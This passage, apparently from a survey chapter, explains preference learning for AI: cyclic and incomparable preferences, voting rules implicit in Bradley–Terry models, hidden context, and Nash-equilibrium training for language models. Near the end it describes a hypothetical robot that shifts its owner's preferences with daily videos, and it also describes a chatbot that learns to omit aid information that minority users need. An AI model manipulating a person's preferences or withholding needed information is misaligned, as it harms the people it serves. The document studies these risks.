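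In the driving simulator, the system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action. The person sees the predicted path and takes over if it would crash the car or take it off the road. The system then records the person's action as preferred to the car's in the current state and in the next L predicted states. It trains the policy with the same loss as the Dual-Feedback Actor, plus a term for imitating the person.

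The person never judged the predicted states, so a larger L makes the copied preferences less reliable. A swerve that avoids an obstacle now might take the car off the road half a second later. Cai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions,

J(person) − J(agent) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist),

where ε is the training error, δ_pref is the error in the copied preferences, and δ_dist is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the agent visits. Increasing L reduces the mismatch but adds to the error in the preferences. In the driving task, the best compromise was L = 4, or 0.4 seconds.

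With a human expert, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, and the expert controlled the car for 2,900 of them. The best other method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control. The expert's own success rate was 95%.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the human with a trained neural network. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for preferences alone. Replacing the rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38%, so comparing the expert's action with the agent's own mistake seems important. All the experiments were in simulation, and the method assumes that the expert always knows the right correction.

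### When asking for a comparison has consequences

In some applications, showing someone two options affects what happens next. A shopping site might show a user two products to see which one they click, and those products may also affect what the user looks at afterwards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies how quickly a system can learn in this setting. At each state it visits, the system picks two of K options and learns only which one the user prefers. The user's preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes and needn't fit any utility function, so the system scores each option by the chance that the user would prefer it to a randomly chosen option. The loss for showing a pair is the average chance that the user would prefer a randomly chosen option to each of the two shown.

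Suppose there are S states, H steps per episode and T episodes, and the system knows how its choices affect the next state. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that, for large T, the smallest total shortfall that any algorithm can guarantee relative to the best fixed policy grows in proportion to

(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average shortfall per episode therefore takes eight times as many episodes. If the pair didn't affect the next state, the total would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or half as large for episodes of eight steps. The difference arises because, in the worst case, the comparisons that reveal the best option also lead to bad states for the rest of the episode.

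The main algorithm makes a random comparison with a small probability at each state it visits. It can use each comparison to estimate the scores of all K actions in that state. A faster version uses estimated action values to update the policy separately in each state. The performance difference lemma justifies these separate updates, but the faster version has a weaker guarantee.

Unlike a robot that just picks the preferred action, these algorithms plan ahead by adding up losses over the episode. However, the scores, like other same-state comparisons, don't measure whether one state is better than another, so planning with them can lead to a worse state. If a user likes all the options in one state equally, each scores ½. A clear favourite in another state scores higher even if it is only the best of several bad options, so the system would rather take the user there.

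## What if a person's preferences fit no utility function, or miss what they value?

The methods so far assume that a person's answers reflect a utility function, even if errors, beliefs or unknown constants obscure it. But there may be no such function, because a person's preferences can be circular or leave some options unranked. A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent. Preferences that do fit a utility function may still be a poor guide to what the person values.

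### Cycles from a sensible rule

In 1954 Kenneth May observed that people who judge options on several criteria can easily form cyclic preferences. Suppose a person scores the actions at the junction from 1 to 3 on progress, safety and energy saved. They prefer whichever of two actions scores higher on at least two criteria.

| Action | Progress | Safety | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 3 | 1 | 2 |
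| Road | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stop | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Stopping is only the second safest option because other vehicles use the junction. The ledge beats the road on progress and energy, the road beats stopping on progress and safety, and stopping beats the ledge on safety and energy. If the person prefers whichever option is better on two of the three criteria, their preferences are not transitive, so no utility function fits them, even though the person has made no mistakes.

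Suppose the person follows this rule 88% of the time. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three actions the same utility and predicts an even split on every question. If the dataset contains no comparisons of stopping with the ledge, the model puts the ledge 2 above the road and the road 2 above stopping. It predicts that the person will choose the ledge over stopping 98% of the time, but the true figure is 12%. Omitting a different pair would give a different action the highest utility. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about cycles among annotators, where omitting some pairs can decide which option wins.

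The cycle arises because the rule counts how many criteria favor an action and ignores by how much. If the person added up the scores, all three actions would tie at 6. If they counted progress double, the ledge would win with 9, ahead of the road with 8 and stopping with 7. So a designer can sometimes remove a cycle by asking the person how the criteria trade off, if the person has an answer.

Another remedy is to keep the cycle and redefine "best". If the robot always takes the same action, the person prefers some other action. But if it takes each action a third of the time, no alternative beats it on average. Compared with always taking the ledge, for example, it wins when it stops, loses when it takes the road and draws when it takes the ledge. These probabilities are a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose an action and the player whose action the person prefers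 wins. When both players use them, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

If some preferences are stronger than others, the probabilities change. Suppose the person prefers the ledge to the road by 1, the road to stopping by 1, and stopping to the ledge by 2. In equilibrium, the robot then takes the road half the time, takes the ledge a quarter of the time, and stops a quarter of the time. It is less clear whether the person would want this, because whatever the robot does on a given visit, they would have preferred another action.

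### Options that a person can't compare

Sometimes a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country despite a severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

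Slightly improving one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or can't compare them. If they are indifferent between the ledge and the road, making the ledge slightly wider should make them prefer it. If they can't compare the two, it probably won't. A system that only lets people choose one or the other may get answers close to 50:50 in both cases and infer that the utilities are equal.

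Incomplete preferences also face a money pump argument. Suppose a person can't compare the road with either the wide ledge or a slightly narrower one. They might swap the wide ledge for the road, then the road for the narrower ledge, and end up worse off. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to replies by Thornley and Petersen, who show that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The person would then refuse the second swap without having to rank the road against either ledge.

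Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed for incomparable trajectories from the start. In their cancer simulation, for instance, they don't rank a smaller tumour against milder side effects. A policy can produce many results, so the system needs a way to compare probability distributions over those results without averaging numbers.

They use a form of *stochastic dominance*. One policy dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely to produce that result or a better one. The table applies the probabilities from their abstract example to the cancer case.

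| Result | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 1: this or better | Policy 2: this or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tumour, mild side effects | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Small tumour, severe side effects | 20% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Large tumour, mild side effects | 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Large tumour, severe side effects | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Policy 1 dominates policy 2 because it does at least as well in every row. But this definition can give odd results. Suppose a third policy produces the best result half the time and the worst result otherwise, while a fourth produces each of the two middle results half the time. The third dominates the fourth because it has 50% against 0% in the first row and equal figures in the others, even though only the third ever produces the worst result. A stricter definition that also compared the chances of avoiding the worst result would rank neither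 policy above the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues present their definition as one reasonable choice among several.

To rank the actions in a state, the method first finds all the policies that no other policy dominates. Any action that one of these policies takes in that state gets the top rank. The method then sets those policies aside and repeats the process with the rest to find the second-best actions, and so on. If the person can't compare the ledge with the road but prefers both to stopping, the ledge and the road share first place. A learning algorithm can use this ranking, but the ranking no longer shows whether the person was indifferent between two tied actions or couldn't compare them.

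Other representations can leave two actions unranked. For example, a system can give each action a range of utilities and rank two actions only when their ranges don't overlap. If the ledge's range is 5 to 11, the road's is 6 to 8 and stopping is worth 0, both routes rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. The robot then needs another way to choose between the routes, such as asking the person.

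### Many people, one ranking

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose the three columns of scores in the junction table belong to three people instead of three criteria. The first person ranks the ledge first, then the road, then stopping. The second ranks the road first, then stopping, then the ledge. The third ranks stopping first, then the ledge, then the road. Two of the three prefer the ledge to the road, two prefer the road to stopping, and two prefer stopping to the ledge. This is *Condorcet's paradox*. None of the options is a *Condorcet winner*, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines as an option that a majority prefers to every other option.

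A system that fits a single utility function still has to rank the actions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count* if the dataset samples all pairs equally and has unlimited answers. The Borda count is a score used in voting, equal here to an option's average chance of beating the others. A designer who pools comparisons this way has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

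The Borda count has some well-known weaknesses. People can gain by lying. Someone who wants the ledge to finish ahead of the road can help by saying that the road is worse than stopping, even if they don't believe it. Adding a duplicate option can also change the winner. In the three-person example, every action wins half its comparisons on average. If a second road identical to the first is added, the ledge has two roads to beat, each with probability 2/3. It still beats stopping with probability 1/3, so its Borda count rises to 56% and it wins. The roads stay at 50% and stopping falls to 44%.

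*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that assign probabilities to the options instead of choosing a single winner, and notes that exact duplicates don't affect these methods. In the example, the ledge and stopping would each keep a probability of 1/3, and the two roads would share the remaining third.

### When the better option usually loses

A majority can also favour the option that is worse on average. In an example from Casper and colleagues, people who compare single outcomes choose action A (always 1) over action B (10 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0, so 4 on average) 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This is closer to comparing medians, which are 1 for A and 0 for B, than to comparing averages. Raising B's prize from 10 to 1,000 would not change any of the answers.

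If the person compares whole batches of outcomes by their totals, the problem can disappear. With two outcomes of each action, A totals 2 and B totals at least 10 unless it fails both times, which happens 36% of the time. So the person prefers B 64% of the time. With five outcomes of each, the person prefers B 92% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answer but that the system doesn't take into account, such as the labeller's identity, the date or the labelling instructions. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users have high incomes. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Students who need the grant would benefit greatly from reading about it, but there are fewer of them, so the system learns to leave the information out.

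Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every option. A and B violate this condition because A's result never varies. They also prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

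They tested this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number, while the others were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability, so every option's average utility equalled its number. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count rather than these averages. By that count, option 1 ranks level with option 0.45, although it is worth more than twice as much on average.

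Noise in people's answers can help when their preferences are pooled. Suppose 40% of people value B at 10, the rest value it at 0, and everyone values A at 1. If nobody makes mistakes, 60% of the answers favour A. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with a scale parameter of 1, those who value B at 10 almost always choose it, while the others choose A only 73% of the time because their preference is weaker. As a result, 56% of all answers favour B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss from pooling by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average the system achieves. That ratio is 4 if the system chooses A and 1 if it chooses B. The paper assumes noisy answers and finds that they allow much better guarantees than error-free ones.

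Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each option, so that wide distributions show where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. In one version of their method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

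They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts designed to elicit one. Their best model with this cautious scoring did so for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious scoring, their models did worse than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%. Cautious scoring suits harmful responses, where even an unlikely low score should count heavily. In the earlier example it would make things worse, because B's worst result is 0, so the robot would always choose A.

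### Planning without a utility function

Methods that handle cyclic preferences in a single choice don't show a robot how to plan over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, by Jonathan Colaço Carr and colleagues, addresses this with the *Markov decision contest*, a model that replaces the reward function with a *preference margin*, M(x,y). The margin measures how strongly the person prefers x to y, where x and y are state-action pairs. Swapping x and y reverses its sign.

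An ordinary reward function gives the margin M(x,y) = r(x) − r(y). A margin can take this form only if, for all x, y and z,

M(x,z) = M(x,y) + M(y,z).

A reward function can reproduce preference margins only if they add up. If x beats y by 2 and y beats z by 7, then x must beat z by 9. Cyclic preferences violate this condition, but so do some preferences without a cycle. For example, if x beats y by 1, y beats z by 1 and x beats z by 1, an ordinal utility function can rank all three, but no reward function reproduces the margins.

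The contest compares two policies by the long-run share of time each spends on each state and action. The first policy's margin over the second is how strongly, on average, the person prefers a random step from the first to a random step from the second. A policy is optimal if its margin over every other policy is at least zero. Finding one means solving the same kind of game as before, except that the players now choose whole policies.

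Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, so the robot doesn't need to remember its history. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that every fixed policy settles into a single long-run pattern wherever it starts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar result, except that the robot never needs to randomise there, as it may have to in a contest.

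With 10 states and three actions in each, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies choose a definite action everywhere. Colaço Carr and colleagues solve the game without listing them by working directly with the shares of time. These shares must add up to 1, and the robot must leave each state as often as it arrives there. Both requirements are linear equations. A standard result about linear programs also turns the requirement that the opponent reply as well as possible into linear constraints. With S states and A actions, the resulting program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints, or 41 and 71 in this example. A computer can therefore solve it in polynomial time, as it can an ordinary problem with rewards.

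For larger problems, they propose an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, it scores every step by its average margin over a random step of the current policy. It then estimates each action's long-term total score and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. The final policy divides its time in the same proportions as the policies from all rounds did on average. After K rounds, the largest margin that any opponent could have over it is at most proportional to 1/√K.

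The experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. In 11 of the tasks, the margin was just the difference in an ordinary reward. Hedged Policy Iteration learned significantly faster than an earlier preference-based method on six of these 11 and significantly slower on one. A variant that limits the size of each update was faster on seven and slower on one. The earlier method averages preferences over a whole episode, which probably makes it harder to tell which steps were good. In tests of different averaging windows, longer windows usually gave worse results.

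The other two tasks had cyclic preferences, and both versions of the new algorithm were faster on each. In one, a walking robot's upright posture was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to upright posture. The optimal policy spends a third of the time on each, and the trained policies moved towards this balance. The advantage on both tasks persisted when the system had to learn the margins from 100,000 simulated comparisons. No people took part, so the experiments show that the algorithm can handle cycles efficiently but not that anyone would like the resulting behaviour.

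The contest also needs information that same-state comparisons don't provide. With 10 states and three actions in each, there are 30 state-action pairs and so 435 possible comparisons, of which only 30 are between actions in the same state. The other 405 are between actions in different states, such as taking the road in one and going carefully on the ledge in another. The margin also generalises immediate reward, so if the person already considers long-term results when comparing actions, adding up the margins over time counts later results more than once.

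### Cycles in language-model training

Several methods for training language models also replace the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *General Preference Model*, which represents each response by a vector (a list of numbers). In the simplest case, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response up to half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three responses spaced a third of a turn apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next. Longer vectors combine several such circles.

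Zhang and colleagues built four datasets in which preferences form cycles, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. On RewardBench, a general test of preference models, their model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both used a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%.

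The benefits for the chatbots trained on these preferences were mixed. In one comparison using the smaller preference model, the General Preference Model raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model from 42.1% to 45.6%. But the responses were longer, and the length-corrected win rate fell from 40.0% to 36.1%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that on a single circle no fourth response can beat three that are evenly spaced, because it can beat only those within half a turn. Longer vectors help, but for any fixed length there are still cycles that no single response can beat in full. This matters if, for example, one safe response should beat three unsafe ones whatever the ranking among those three. They add an ordinary utility difference to the cyclic part of the score, so that the safe response can win by having a high enough utility. This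 improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter model.

Other methods train the language model itself towards a Nash equilibrium. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented one called Direct Nash Optimization. Using models from 2024, they raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 31.7% to 45.3%. In theory, the method can learn from cyclic preferences. In practice, an AI annotator rates each response, and the one with the higher rating counts as preferred. Ratings can't form a cycle, so the gain is little evidence of whether allowing for cycles helps. GPT-4o also wrote some of the training responses, rated them all and judged the final results, which may have inflated the gain.

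It is unclear how much cycles matter in real preference data. Tsai and colleagues cite a proof that cycles arise with high probability under one model of random preferences, but real preferences are hardly random, because some responses are better than others in everyone's opinion.

### From preferences to values

Even if none of these problems arises and a utility function fits all of a person's preferences, the system may still misunderstand what the person cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health, and from reasons for acting. A preference shows only which option the person favored.

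They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options by each value that matters, then *commensurates* the results, weighing the values against each other where they can, and finally *decides*. At the junction, one person may choose the ledge because it is quick and another because it has a good view. Both produce the same triple (junction, ledge, road). If someone builds a tunnel that is quicker than the ledge but has no view, the first person will probably want the robot to use it and the second won't.

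A supporter of utility functions could reply that U can treat speed and scenery as features and give each a weight. With enough varied comparisons, the system would learn that the two people have different weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps but raise two objections. First, using weights requires that people can always trade one value for another, which preferential gaps contradict. Second, some values are hard to reduce to features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

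People may also weigh their values differently in different situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where most people will trade cost against quality or time against comfort, but they doubt it can represent someone's preferences across a whole life. Labellers rarely report preferences that broad. They usually judge how well a robot did its job or how closely a response followed the instructions, and someone can judge that a robot did its job well without wanting the job done.

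*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats much of this criticism. It adds that current training methods treat people's preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as if they were uniform and never changed.

### Preferences that the system changes

Preferences change, and the system that learns them may be one of the causes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, and experience can change all of them. Even asking someone a question can affect their preferences. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people were more favourable towards a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Other studies found that people come to like an option more after choosing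 it, particularly if their original preference was weak.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that a system can't count as aligned merely because it satisfies people's preferences, since it could have done so by changing them. Suppose a robot shows its owner a video of an enjoyable ledge walk every morning. At first, the owner chooses the ledge over the road 12% of the time, and a year later 88% of the time. If the designer retrains the robot on the new answers, it takes the ledge and its owner is satisfied. The triples are the same whether the owner learned that the ledge is safer than they thought or the robot talked them into a risk they would once have refused.

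Kanwal and Tran propose making the person's preferences and beliefs part of the state, so that the system must predict how its actions will affect them. The system aims to improve the person's well-being within limits on how it may change those preferences and beliefs. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of preference. Another, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back from the end, not prefer that things had gone differently.

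Reflective endorsement is hard to use alone, because the system may also have shaped the preferences the person has when looking back. An owner whom the robot has thoroughly persuaded will endorse the whole year. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, but their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they haven't tested. Such limits can also easily be too strict. They discuss earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, which required a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in realistic cases it may be almost the only policy that does.

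### The case for a proxy that can change

Someone can accept most of these criticisms and still collect action preferences, because the critics' own proposals also need evidence about what people value, and much of it comes from people's choices and feedback. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a person's true well-being isn't observable, so the system must estimate it imperfectly from behaviour, feedback and language. A comparison between actions at the junction is one piece of such feedback. It is easy to collect, concerns a concrete choice, and can contradict a designer's theory of what the person ought to want.

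A utility function also summarizes a person's preferences compactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a complete list of someone's comparisons would represent gaps and cycles faithfully, but would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. An approximate utility function at least makes a prediction about the tunnel, and the person can correct it.

This defence works only if the designer treats preferences as evidence of what the owner values, not as the goal. If the goal is to satisfy the recorded preferences, the robot with the morning videos has succeeded. A designer who treats them as evidence has to explain the jump from 12% to 88%, and could ask the owner what changed their mind or check whether people who never watched the videos changed theirs too.

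Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss correcting preferences by aiming for what people would prefer if they were better informed or had thought longer. That would help if the owner had simply been wrong about the width of the ledge. They think it fails when someone's values change, as when they take up a new way of life, because then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are mistaken.

Correction also requires recording more than triples. If the dataset includes who answered, when, and what they had seen beforehand, the designer can tell a disagreement between people from one person's change of mind. A third button for "I can't compare these" would stop the system from recording a preference where the person has none, and a short note of the reason could distinguish the owner who likes the view from the one in a hurry. All of this makes each comparison slower and more expensive, so a designer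 with a fixed budget would collect fewer.
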